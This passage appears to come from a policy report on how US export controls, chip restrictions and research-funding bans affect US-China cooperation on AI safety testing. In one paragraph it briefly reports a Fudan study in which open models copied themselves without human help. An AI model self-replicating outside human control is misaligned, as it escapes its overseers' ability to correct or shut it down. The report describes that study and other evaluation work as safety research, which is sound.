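Suppose an American university and a Chinese one want to test how well AI agents can attack computers. The American university has a published paper, an unpublished set of test prompts, a company's permission to use its closed model, and time on a computing cluster in the United States. The table covers the case where the work has no link to weapons or military intelligence.

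| What the Americans share | Partner not on the Entity List | Partner on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Published paper | No licence | No licence |
| Prompts they intend to publish | No licence | No licence |
| Prompts they intend to keep secret | Probably no licence for plain questions; possibly one for attack code | Licence |
| Use of the closed model over the internet | Probably no licence | Probably no licence |
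| A copy of the closed weights | Possibly no licence | Licence |
| Computing time | Probably no licence | Probably no licence |

A published paper is outside the regulations, whoever reads it. But if its authors explain on a call how they got a difficult experiment to work, they may be releasing unpublished technology. That explanation is also outside the regulations if it is part of research they intend to publish.

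The Americans can send the prompts to their co-authors now if the team intends to publish them with the final paper. If the prompts are to stay secret, whether they can be shared depends on their content. A prompt such as "Break into this practice server and retrieve the file" gives an attacker almost no information and may not count as technology at all. An answer key with working attack code is much closer to the intrusion technology on the Control List. The team could reduce the problem by sending only the questions, although sending them to a listed partner might still require a licence.

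Access to the model is the least certain item. The Chinese scientists could use it over the internet without a licence under the bureau's published opinions, but not under the reasoning behind the June order. Even if access is not an export, a particular answer might be, and researchers studying cyberattacks would be seeking answers of that kind. The company would probably ask Commerce before giving them access, or refuse.

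The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export, so the Chinese team could probably run its tests on the American cluster. The chips are under much tighter control, but they would stay in the United States. But in May 2025, Commerce warned that providers may need a licence if they know a Chinese party will use their computers to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The Remote Access Security Act would give the department wider powers over the computing time and the model.

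The Americans could avoid most of this by running the Chinese team's tests themselves and sharing results that both sides intend to publish. That arrangement would be slower, and the Chinese scientists would have to trust results they had not produced.

### The exemption for technical standards

Commerce has already allowed technical cooperation with companies on the Entity List in one field, technical standards. Engineers from rival firms write these standards together, for example for telephone networks. American participants worried that they would break the law by discussing unpublished details in a room with engineers from listed companies, according to the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities”*. If they had stayed away, the listed companies would have had more influence over the standards.

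Commerce revised the rules several times from 2019. In September 2022 it let Americans release certain technology and software to any listed company in the course of standards work. It broadened the exemption in July 2024. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity*, a release is now outside the regulations if it meets two conditions:

- The material is low-risk. It is EAR99, or the Control List restricts it only for anti-terrorism reasons, or it belongs to a few named categories such as some cryptography.
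- The work is for a published standard, or for one that the participants intend to publish.

Some AI safety work may already qualify as standards work. The regulation defines a standard as any document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or related processes, for common and repeated use. The definition also covers procedures for checking compliance. A shared form for reporting AI incidents, or a common method for testing whether an agent obeys a command to stop, could plausibly fit if its authors meant to publish it. An American engineer could then discuss unpublished EAR99 details with a colleague from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence without a licence. Commerce has not said whether it would accept such a project as standards work, so a cautious university would ask first.

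A separate exemption for safety work could have the same limit to low-risk material. It could also name the permitted activities, such as writing incident procedures and developing ways to verify each other's claims. Bucknall and colleagues rate these areas as giving away the least. With an exemption, researchers would not have to choose between publishing a half-finished tool and applying for a licence.

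The condition about publication would be much harder to copy. It suits telephone standards, which are useful only if everyone can read them, but a test of dangerous abilities often has to be kept from developers. If Commerce dropped the condition, it would lose a simple check on abuse, because outsiders can read a published standard and see what the participants were working on. It could instead require participants to deposit a record of each private exchange with the bureau. Officials could then check what had changed hands, but this would bring back some of the paperwork that the exemption was supposed to remove.

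## Do chip export controls make safety cooperation harder?

US chip controls have added to the distrust between Washington and Beijing, but no clear case is known of China cancelling AI safety talks because of them. The controls could make Chinese officials less willing to talk or shift the talks to other subjects, though they don't stop an American from discussing a safety test with a Chinese colleague. The record is short because official AI talks resumed only in 2026, and much of it consists of events that happened close together, which doesn't show that one caused the other.

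### What the controls do

Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for frontier models, both military and civilian. When the department tightened the rules in 2023, it stressed chips critical for military advantage, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023). Chinese officials could therefore read the controls accurately and conclude that Washington wants to hold back Chinese AI.

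The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a step below the company's top Blackwell chips. A January 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, sets conditions for licences to sell advanced chips to China. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what American customers receive, buyers must keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must check each shipment before it leaves the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

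Chinese companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service was outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On 16 November 2026, it announced a rule that made a large exception to that advice. The rule took effect three days later and has two main parts:

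- Suppliers anywhere need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million on the department's scale of processing performance, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.
- Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion to China. Shipments to companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but the supplier must report them.

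The rule also formally rescinded most of the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on model weights.

Renting could matter a great deal to China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7%, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If the United States closed both routes completely, Chinese developers would lose almost two-fifths of the computing power in that forecast. But enforcement will not be perfect, and data centres can still apply for licences.

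China's commerce ministry replied on 17 November that the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. It asked for consultations and threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted on the rule, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, the ministry could have retaliated by letting its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire. Instead, it extended the suspension to 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce but retained a "re-escalation switch".

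### Does Beijing treat safety as containment?

If Washington is openly trying to slow Chinese AI, Chinese officials may assume that American safety proposals have the same purpose. They could then refuse to attend safety talks, or use the meetings to complain about chip controls.

The 2024 talks in Geneva are the best evidence that chip export controls make safety cooperation harder. According to China's account of the meeting, its delegation protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI. The mismatched delegations may also have hurt the talks, but the controls evidently gave the Chinese side a grievance to raise.

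Chinese officials clearly oppose the controls. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that the November rule "unreasonably suppresses the development of China's high-tech industries" and called it economic coercion, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. His complaint was about companies, trade and supply chains, and he did not extend it to the AI dialogue. Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry made much the same objections to an earlier tightening in June.

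Chinese suspicion of AI safety itself is easier to find when a proposal would slow China down. In September, the state newspaper China Daily attacked American executives' calls to slow frontier development. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to react the same way if Washington uses safety talks to press it on open models. A warning about a runaway agent wouldn't slow anyone down, so it should raise much less suspicion.

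The table sets four US measures beside China's response and what happened to official AI talks.

| US measure | China's response | Official AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| Wider chip controls, December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium and other minerals to the US | None until 2026 |
| Restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, September 2025 | Broad controls on rare earths | None until 2026 |
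| Guidance on chip sales to Chinese companies' branches abroad, 31 May 2026 | Protest on 4 June | Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in September |
| Data centre rule, 16 November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures | Trump and Xi met on 19 November; no known working session by early December |

Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain that the May guidance requires a licence even when a Chinese company's branch is outside China.

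The first two rows provide little evidence about how the controls affect safety talks, because there were none to cancel. The controls may help explain why official talks lapsed after 2024, but the United States also changed presidents, and the two governments had wanted different things from the Geneva talks. That leaves two cases, both from a year when Beijing was trying to preserve a trade truce.

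China retaliated through trade after a series of US restrictions on Chinese companies. In August 2026, it tightened export controls on drones, began a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on a countermeasure list, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). The AI dialogue still went ahead the next month. Retaliating through trade makes sense because a gallium shortage hurts American manufacturers, whereas cancelling a safety dialogue would do the United States little harm and deprive China of warnings it might need.

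The November dispute may have hurt the prospects for talks, though for a different reason. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research thinks the chance of AI safety talks has probably narrowed since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, she says that China sees an internal fight in the United States and that its officials "don't really know who they can talk to". Bessent had publicly complained that Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department was slow to restrict some chip exports. If Guo is right, a strict chip policy with one official clearly in charge might damage the talks less than a milder one that the cabinet is fighting over.

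A bill introduced in Congress in April may be a harder test for safety cooperation than earlier export controls. It would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit expects Beijing to treat as "a pretty big red line".

### Separate agendas, same officials

Some people who disagree about how strict export controls should be still want to keep them out of safety talks. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said in September that controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the proposed AI discussions, according to Khaama Press. Officials can therefore discuss risks such as an escaped AI agent without first agreeing on chip controls.

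The Shenzhen meeting seems to support this approach. It took place on the day the data centre rule came into force, yet Trump did not mention AI chips in his opening remarks, and neither did China in its account of the talks. In that account, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect their understanding on military AI.

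But both leaders had strong reasons to meet regardless of AI safety. Xi was hosting the APEC summit, and the trade truce was due to expire in January. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Xi needs Trump in order to stop further export controls. If so, the new rule may have made Xi more eager to meet. A friendly hour-long meeting between presidents is also weak evidence of whether engineers from the two countries could compare tests while their governments fight over chips.

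The AI dialogue is less separate from chip disputes in practice than it is formally. China's commerce ministry said in September that the first dialogue had taken place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same mechanism deals with tariffs and the trade truce. If a chip dispute ended the truce, the AI dialogue could lose its forum even though chips had never been on its agenda.

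Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, is also involved in chip controls. His department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the data centre rule, according to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it. To Beijing, the official offering to exchange warnings about AI is therefore also cutting off its access to computing power. His seniority helps because he can speak for the administration on both subjects, but specialists from agencies with no part in chip policy might find it easier to keep a technical conversation going during a dispute.

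Diplomacy may in turn affect the controls. Trump has put off tougher chip limits, according to US media reports that CNA cites. When asked before the Shenzhen trip about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." Supporters of strict controls could reasonably worry that regular AI talks would create more occasions for such delays.

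### Would a longer US lead allow more caution?

Some supporters of chip controls believe the controls make AI safer, because a developer that is far ahead can spend more time testing a model before release without being overtaken. Bessent made a related argument after Shenzhen, saying a continuing American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

The argument first requires that the controls lengthen the lead. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, but the best open models, many of them Chinese, are only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. Evasion of the controls may explain part of the difference between these two gaps. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed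 their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. His claim rests on his own research and a post on X. If he is right, the controls have achieved less than policymakers hoped, but enforcing them properly could still make a large difference.

A longer lead over China can improve safety only if American companies spend the extra time on safety, and their main competitors are often each other. Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of its closest American rival and six months ahead of the best Chinese company. If it adds three months of testing, it will still be three months ahead of the Chinese company but two months behind the American one. It would fall behind its American rival even if its lead over the Chinese company were nine months. The American companies would have to slow down together, through an agreement or a law, and Trump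 has rejected calls to slow AI development.

Export controls could also push Chinese developers to take more risks. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a capable state that falls behind a hostile rival may gamble on immature technology. Chinese developers who had lost their rented chips might cut testing first to keep up. The controls would then give American companies more time for caution and Chinese companies less. Whether that lowers the total risk depends on which companies are building the more dangerous systems and how they would have used the time.

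The argument is more convincing if American developers discover a serious danger in their newest models. A one-year lead would let them stop and investigate without worrying that a Chinese company would soon release something similar, whereas with a two-month lead they would have to involve China almost at once.

### Trading chips for safety commitments

The United States has exchanged relief from export controls for Chinese concessions before, though on minerals rather than safety. Its September 2025 restrictions on subsidiaries threatened many Chinese companies. It suspended them for a year, and in exchange China suspended its new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). In a similar deal on safety, the United States could license better chips, and China could, for example, stop its companies from publishing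 the weights of models that could help people make biological weapons.

Such a deal could extend the existing licence conditions. Commerce already requires the seller to submit its chips for testing and the buyer to screen its remote users. It could also require the buyer to test its frontier models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. Officials could approve shipments in small batches and stop if the buyer broke its promise. But chips already delivered would keep working, and American officials would struggle to tell an honest test report from a false one.

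MacCarthy and Schonander reject this kind of bargain, using almost the same example of trading stronger chips for limits on open models. They argue that it would turn the AI dialogue into an arms control negotiation before the two sides had built any trust.

If Beijing expects chips in return for testing its models, it also has a reason to delay tests that it would otherwise have required for its own protection. But without bargaining, dialogue can get China to do only what it already wants to do. That may be enough for incident warnings, which help both countries, but it is unlikely to be enough for open models, because Chinese companies gain customers by publishing them while the whole world shares the risk.

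American bargaining power also depends on which chips are on offer. H200 orders have been scarce, which suggests that Beijing wouldn't give up much for more of them. The demand for rented chips abroad suggests that Chinese companies want better hardware, but selling them better chips would give up more of the American lead. Trump told Fox News that the United States could allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once those chips are no longer the most advanced, so Chinese negotiators have little reason to make concessions now for chips they expect to be able to buy later.

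It is also uncertain whether Trump could keep his side of a deal. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group says they are signalling that they will push for strict controls on advanced chips. Beijing would have to consider whether a chip licence granted in 2026 would remain valid under the next Congress. Washington would have to consider whether China would keep a safety promise after the last chips were delivered.

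### Computing power for Chinese safety tests

The effect of the controls on Chinese safety testing mostly has to be inferred. Tests need chips. For example, testers may have to run an agent hundreds of times, for hours at a stretch, to find out whether it can carry out a cyberattack. A laboratory short of chips has to divide them between training new models, serving customers and testing, and testing brings in no money.

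Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one at the frontier. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published test results while the export controls were in force, so the controls don't prevent testing. They are more likely to limit how many tests a laboratory can run, or how large a model it can build for safety experiments.

The November rule could cut off small laboratories that use far fewer chips than its threshold of about 760. The threshold appears to apply to all the computing power that a data centre provides to Chinese companies, and also to sites that work together as one. A team that rents 40 chips in Malaysia could therefore lose them because a much larger Chinese customer uses the same building. A Chinese partner in a joint study that runs on a university's cluster in the United States is probably unaffected, since the rule applies to chips that are exported, change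 hands or are used abroad.

Commerce could reduce this side effect with an exemption for safety testing. It has already exempted some recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, and it is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. A safety testing exemption would be hard to enforce, because a data centre operator can't easily tell whether a customer is running a cyberattack test to measure a model's abilities or to train the model to do better. A low cap on the number of chips would help, because it would leave enough for most tests but too few to train a frontier model.

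## How do the limits on research collaboration work, and what would proposed laws add?

The main rule in force bars the Pentagon from funding fundamental research that American universities do with any of 130 listed foreign institutions, 88 of them Chinese. Professors can still work with the same people using other funding. A bill introduced in May 2026 would apply a similar ban to all federal research funding. An earlier bill, which the House passed in 2025, would have denied federal grants to researchers with ties to China, possibly including past ties. Neither the rule nor the pending bills exempt AI safety research.

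### Who is on the Pentagon's list?

Congress ordered the Section 1286 list in the defence act for fiscal 2019, and the Pentagon updates it at least once a year. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, says early versions focused on China's defence industry, including seven universities with close ties to it. Civilian universities began to appear in 2025.

The Pentagon's July 2026 update to its blacklist added some of the best-known Chinese institutions, including Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University (Frontado, 2026, *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities*). It also added Shandong University, the University of International Relations and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Herald Business' *Pentagon adds 88 Chinese research institutions to sanctions list; Beijing vows retaliation*. That headline is misleading,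 because 88 is the total number of Chinese institutions on the list, about ten more than a year earlier.

Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong both do AI safety research. In December 2024, a Fudan team reported that two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had copied themselves without human help in at least half of its trials. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong built R-Judge, which tests whether a model can recognise when an AI agent is doing something dangerous. Shandong University is much less prominent in the field.

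The Pentagon's list leaves out a large part of China's AI safety community. The July 2026 update, titled *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, doesn't name Tsinghua, Peking or Zhejiang universities. It also omits the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, although the Beijing academy is on the Commerce Department's Entity List. It does name one part of Tsinghua, the Center for International Security and Strategy, which takes part in unofficial AI dialogues with Americans.

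A professor can therefore use Pentagon money to study AI evaluations with a computer scientist at Tsinghua but not with one at Fudan. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a harder case. The list names the academy "and select affiliates", followed by ten institutes. One of these, the Institute of Computing Technology, has a laboratory for AI safety. The academy's Institute of Automation, where the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi works, is not among the ten, and it is unclear from the document whether listing the academy also covers its unlisted institutes.

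Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that every listed institution "has demonstrated problematic behavior" and that many were diverting American research funds, according to The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*. The published list includes no evidence against individual institutions. Kharon found that a laboratory in Shanghai Jiao Tong's materials science school had worked on hypersonic weapons, and that Fudan's microelectronics school names among its goals "military-civil fusion", a policy under which China's civilian institutions are supposed to help modernise its armed forces.

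These findings do not concern either university's AI safety researchers. But an American professor is unlikely to find out what a Chinese university passes on to the army, which is a reasonable argument for listing whole universities. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "politicizing, weaponizing and instrumentalizing" scientific cooperation and promised to protect the interests of Chinese institutions.

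### What the funding bar forbids

For years the list mainly served as a warning. Section 238 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 gave it legal force by forbidding the Pentagon to fund fundamental research "in collaboration with" a listed academic institution or anyone who works for one. Section 215 of the 2026 act extended the ban for a year. An assistant secretary can waive it case by case, but only if doing so serves US national security interests. Mondaq (2026), a legal news site, describes the act's definition of collaboration as broad, and the Pentagon says the ban also covers using a listed institution's equipment.

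Export rules largely exempt fundamental research, so the bar restricts work that a professor could otherwise share freely. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* describes a Reagan administration policy, still formally in force, that such research should stay as unrestricted as possible. The bar also departs from that policy.

How far the bar reaches depends on whose description one follows:

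- **The statute** forbids awards made "for the specific purposes" of joint research with a listed institution. A robotics grant wouldn't become unlawful because its holder wrote an unrelated paper with a Fudan colleague.
- **The Pentagon's notice to researchers** refers to any fundamental research that "involves collaboration" with a listed institution. It warns that working with someone affiliated with one may count against a researcher who applies for federal money.
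- **The Association of American Universities (AAU)** reads the bar more narrowly. AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* says that it applies if a researcher receives support from a listed institution. Simply writing a paper together might not count.

Universities have to decide long before a case reaches court, so their lawyers will probably follow the Pentagon's notice, even though a court would start with the statute. The notice requires researchers to disclose all affiliations with listed institutions and warns that an incomplete report may break federal law. Mondaq adds that universities risk claims for defrauding the government and that individual professors could face prosecution. The Pentagon added to the pressure in August 2026 by ordering 30 universities to audit their foreign partnerships.

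The bar is also temporary. Section 215 covers money for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. The Pentagon may still be spending some of that money, but the bar won't cover fiscal 2027 money unless Congress extends it again. Even without an extension, officials could turn down a project with a listed partner, because they already assess each proposal's risks separately.

### The science agreement and the National Science Foundation

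Official scientific cooperation between the US and China rests on an agreement first signed in 1979. The two countries renewed it for five years in December 2024 but narrowed it to basic research between government agencies. The State Department said the new version would not support work on critical and emerging technologies. The White House's 2024 list of those technologies includes AI and methods for making it safer, so government scientists can't rely on the agreement for a joint AI safety project. The agreement doesn't stop university researchers from working together, since they never needed it to do so.

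The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American computer science, may matter more to professors than the Pentagon does. In May 2026, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, the NSF was considering a ban on using its money for work with institutions on the government's restricted lists, or with their employees, starting the next fiscal year. The ban would affect professors who have never applied for a Pentagon grant. If the NSF used the Entity List, the ban would also cover institutions that the Pentagon's does not, such as the Beijing academy.

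### Hawley's AI decoupling bill

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the most sweeping proposal in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban trade in AI technology and intellectual property between the two countries. It would also bar Americans from investing in Chinese AI and from doing AI research in China or with Chinese organisations it classes as entities of concern.

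The ban would apply regardless of who paid for the research. Violating the trade provisions would carry the penalties in US export control law, which include up to 20 years in prison. These provisions cover imports as well as exports, so they could stop American safety researchers from downloading Chinese models to test them. Neither chamber is known to have voted on the bill.

### The SAFE Research Act

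The SAFE Research Act came closer to becoming law. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wrote it. The House added it to its fiscal 2026 defence bill, which passed mostly on party lines.

A House bill would have denied federal research money to anyone affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity". *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with 'Hostile' Foreign Ties* (Zhang, 2025) explains that researchers would have stayed ineligible for five years after ending such a tie, unless they ended it within 90 days of the bill's passage. Agency heads could have granted waivers case by case.

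If the bill had become law on 1 January 2026, a professor who ended a disqualifying partnership that March would have stayed eligible for federal grants. If she had waited until June, she would have been ineligible until June 2031.

Applicants would also have had to disclose five years of collaborations, gifts and travel involving China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In a joint letter, the AAU and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities argued that the bill would "retroactively punish" scientists who had published with certain foreign partners in the previous five years (AAU and APLU, 2025).

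The 90-day grace period seems to offer some protection against that, but it suits a partnership, which a university can cancel, better than a published paper. A professor who wrote a paper with a Chinese colleague in 2023 would be safe if the tie ended when the paper appeared, but if co-authorship counted as a continuing affiliation, she could do nothing to end it.

Negotiators dropped the SAFE Research Act from the final 2026 defence act in December 2025 (McKenzie, 2025, *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science*). They also removed a three-year restriction on lead researchers who worked with foreign entities of concern, and a Senate ban on contracts between Pentagon-funded universities and such entities. The Senate has since tried again to enact the contract ban.

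### The May 2026 bill

In May 2026, Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would bar the use of federal research money to collaborate with an institution on a US government restricted list, or with a person "associated with" such an institution.

The bill defines research collaboration as "any activity conducted as part of a federally funded research award". Its examples include joint projects, co-authorship, sharing data or software, visiting posts and joint supervision of students, and an agency could add other activities. Co-authoring a paper therefore counts only when federal money supports the work.

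The list of lists has 15 entries, including the Section 1286 list, the Entity List and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The last entry covers any other list that the president or certain cabinet members use to restrict dealings with foreign organisations. An administration could therefore add institutions to the ban without returning to Congress.

The bill has no look-back period and states no penalty beyond the ban on using the money. The White House science office would write guidance on enforcement, which would have to define "associated with" a listed institution because the bill doesn't. The phrase could cover only staff, as in the Pentagon's bar, or also students, visiting scholars and people with unpaid honorary posts.

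An agency head could grant a waiver if it is necessary to advance US national security interests, or if the work has a specific goal in science, public health or national security that researchers couldn't reasonably reach without the foreign partner. The agency would have to tell Congress within 30 days whom it had exempted and why. Neither chamber is known to have voted on the bill by early December 2026.

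### The 2027 defence bills

*Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence act, would extend the existing funding bar to fiscal 2027 money under Section 224. Section 220 would make the Pentagon's research security programme, including its list of institutions, a permanent part of federal law. It would also restrict contracts, regardless of who paid for the work.

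From 1 January 2028, the bill would bar universities that do Pentagon-funded research from entering into contracts with a "covered nation", a category that includes China, or with a foreign entity of concern. It defines "contract" broadly to include any affiliation or agreement that involves the university's name, time, services or resources, so a memorandum of understanding with no money attached could count.

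The exceptions cover study abroad, some visiting professorships, ordinary purchases and most existing overseas campuses. For any other contract, a university would need a waiver from the defence secretary, who would have to find that the contract helped the university's mission and students, and that it promoted American security, stability and economic vitality.

The definition of a foreign entity of concern relies on lists such as the Entity List and the list of Chinese military companies, but not on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list. Beihang University would qualify because it is on the Entity List. Fudan wouldn't qualify merely for being on the Section 1286 list, although lawyers might argue that a contract with a Chinese state university is a contract with China.

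The House passed its 2027 defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk. A week earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its committee's version. That version was still the Senate's text in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the House bill. The two chambers still have to agree on a single text, and no final version was known by early December.

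Any of these bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats, who mostly opposed the House defence bills that carried Moolenaar's proposal in 2025 and passed in 2026, will then control both chambers. Defence acts usually pass in December, so the extension of the funding bar has a much better chance than Moolenaar's separate bill.

The table compares the current rule with the three proposals tied to federal funding.

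| | Funding bar in force | SAFE Research Act | May 2026 bill | Senate's 2027 contract ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Pentagon awards to universities for fundamental research | Federal research grants from all agencies | Federal research awards from all agencies | Universities that do Pentagon-funded research |
| **Foreign partners** | Academic institutions on the Section 1286 list and their employees | "Hostile foreign entities", which universities feared could mean any Chinese university | Institutions on 15 kinds of list and people associated with them | Covered nations, including China, and entities on several lists |
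| **What counts as collaboration** | A broad range of joint activity | Affiliations, including co-authorship according to universities | Any joint activity under an award, including co-authorship | Agreements involving a university's name, time, services or resources |
| **Look-back** | None stated | Five years | None | None |
| **Penalty** | No Pentagon money for the joint work | No federal grants until five years after the tie ends | No federal money for the joint work | None stated |
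| **Exceptions** | National security waiver | Waivers; ties ended within 90 days | Waivers on two grounds | Waivers; study abroad, some visiting posts, purchases and campuses |
| **Status, early December 2026** | In force for fiscal 2026 money | Dropped in December 2025 | Introduced; no known vote | In the committee's bill; no known final text |

### The sponsors' case

Moolenaar said that American universities "should never be a pipeline" for the Chinese Communist Party's military ambitions. He based the SAFE Research Act on his committee's investigations of Pentagon-funded work with Chinese partners. Banks argued that Beijing shouldn't receive "a single dime" of American research funding, directly or indirectly. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026) says that the May bill defines collaboration broadly to cover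 every route by which technology might reach China.

The argument about money is weak for a jointly written paper, because a Fudan scientist paid by his own university receives nothing from his American co-author's grant. The argument about knowledge is stronger, because people who work together for months can pass on know-how that never reaches the published paper. Sponsors can also point out that a ban based on public lists is easier to apply than one that requires each professor to investigate her partner's military ties.

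But the May bill covers research on every subject, although Moolenaar spoke of Chinese researchers working on dual-use technologies when he introduced it. The same ban would apply to grants for research on childhood asthma and on missile guidance.

### The universities' objections

American universities accept some restrictions. The Association of American Universities (AAU) argued for extending the Pentagon's bar in the 2026 act. It liked that the bar relied on a single list that universities already checked. The AAU took that position in 2025, before the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to the list, so its members may find the same rule more burdensome now.

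The AAU and APLU objected to the SAFE Research Act mainly because it covered too much. They said its definitions could reach every research agreement, language programme and professional conference that an American university shared with a Chinese one, as well as a professor's work with a former student who had returned to China because of visa requirements. The associations thought universities would end almost all contact with China to protect their federal funding.

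The associations also argued that the United States learns from joint research. They said that Chinese scientists lead in some fields, and that ending partnerships would put "a blindfold" on Americans who need to know what those scientists are doing. They quoted Pentagon guidance from August 2025, which warned that attempts to constrain open research would probably be counterproductive. That warning is hard to reconcile with the growing list unless the Pentagon believes that the listed institutions are exceptional, and they are becoming less exceptional now that the list has 88 Chinese entries.

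The Asian American Scholar Forum warned that vague rules could lead to biased enforcement, especially against scientists of Chinese descent. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said the SAFE Research Act's ban on teaching relationships contradicted exemptions in a 2022 science law.

The May bill addresses several of these objections. It isn't retroactive, it restricts only federally funded work, and it puts one office in charge of guidance for all agencies. But it keeps the provision on co-authorship and uses 15 lists instead of the single list that the AAU liked.

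### Example: a paper with a colleague at Fudan

Suppose an American professor and a colleague at Fudan write a paper on how to test AI agents for dangerous behaviour. They publish their methods and results in full, so export rules are unlikely to be a problem. Whether the professor may write the paper depends mainly on who funds her share of the work.

| Rule or proposal | A Pentagon grant pays | An NSF grant pays | No federal money |
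|---|---|---|---|
| Funding bar in force | Forbidden without a waiver | Allowed, but a risk if she seeks Pentagon money | Allowed, with the same risk |
| NSF plan | Not affected | Forbidden | Not affected |
| Hawley's bill | Probably illegal | Probably illegal | Probably illegal |
| SAFE Research Act | Could cost her all federal grants | Could cost her all federal grants | Could cost her all federal grants |
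| May 2026 bill | Forbidden without a waiver | Forbidden without a waiver | Allowed |
| Senate's contract ban | Probably not affected | Probably not affected | Probably not affected |

The first row applies if the Pentagon awarded its grant for the joint work. If it had awarded the grant for something else and the professor used part of it for this paper, it would be less clear whether the statute covered the work. She would still have to explain to her university why Pentagon money had supported work with Fudan.

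The May bill makes a clear distinction, but it would be harder to apply in a laboratory. The professor might write in her own time while a student on an NSF grant runs the experiments on a computer that another federal grant paid for. Scientists normally thank their funders at the end of a paper, and thanking the NSF would be good evidence that the collaboration was part of a federal award. To be safe, she would need private money for the student, the computer and her own time. She could probably find it at a rich university but might have to give up the project at a poorer one.

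The Senate's contract ban probably wouldn't apply, because the two scientists have made no agreement on behalf of their universities and being on the Section 1286 list doesn't by itself make Fudan an entity of concern. The ban could apply if the universities signed a memorandum to share data for the paper. If the colleague worked at Beihang, such a memorandum would almost certainly need a waiver.

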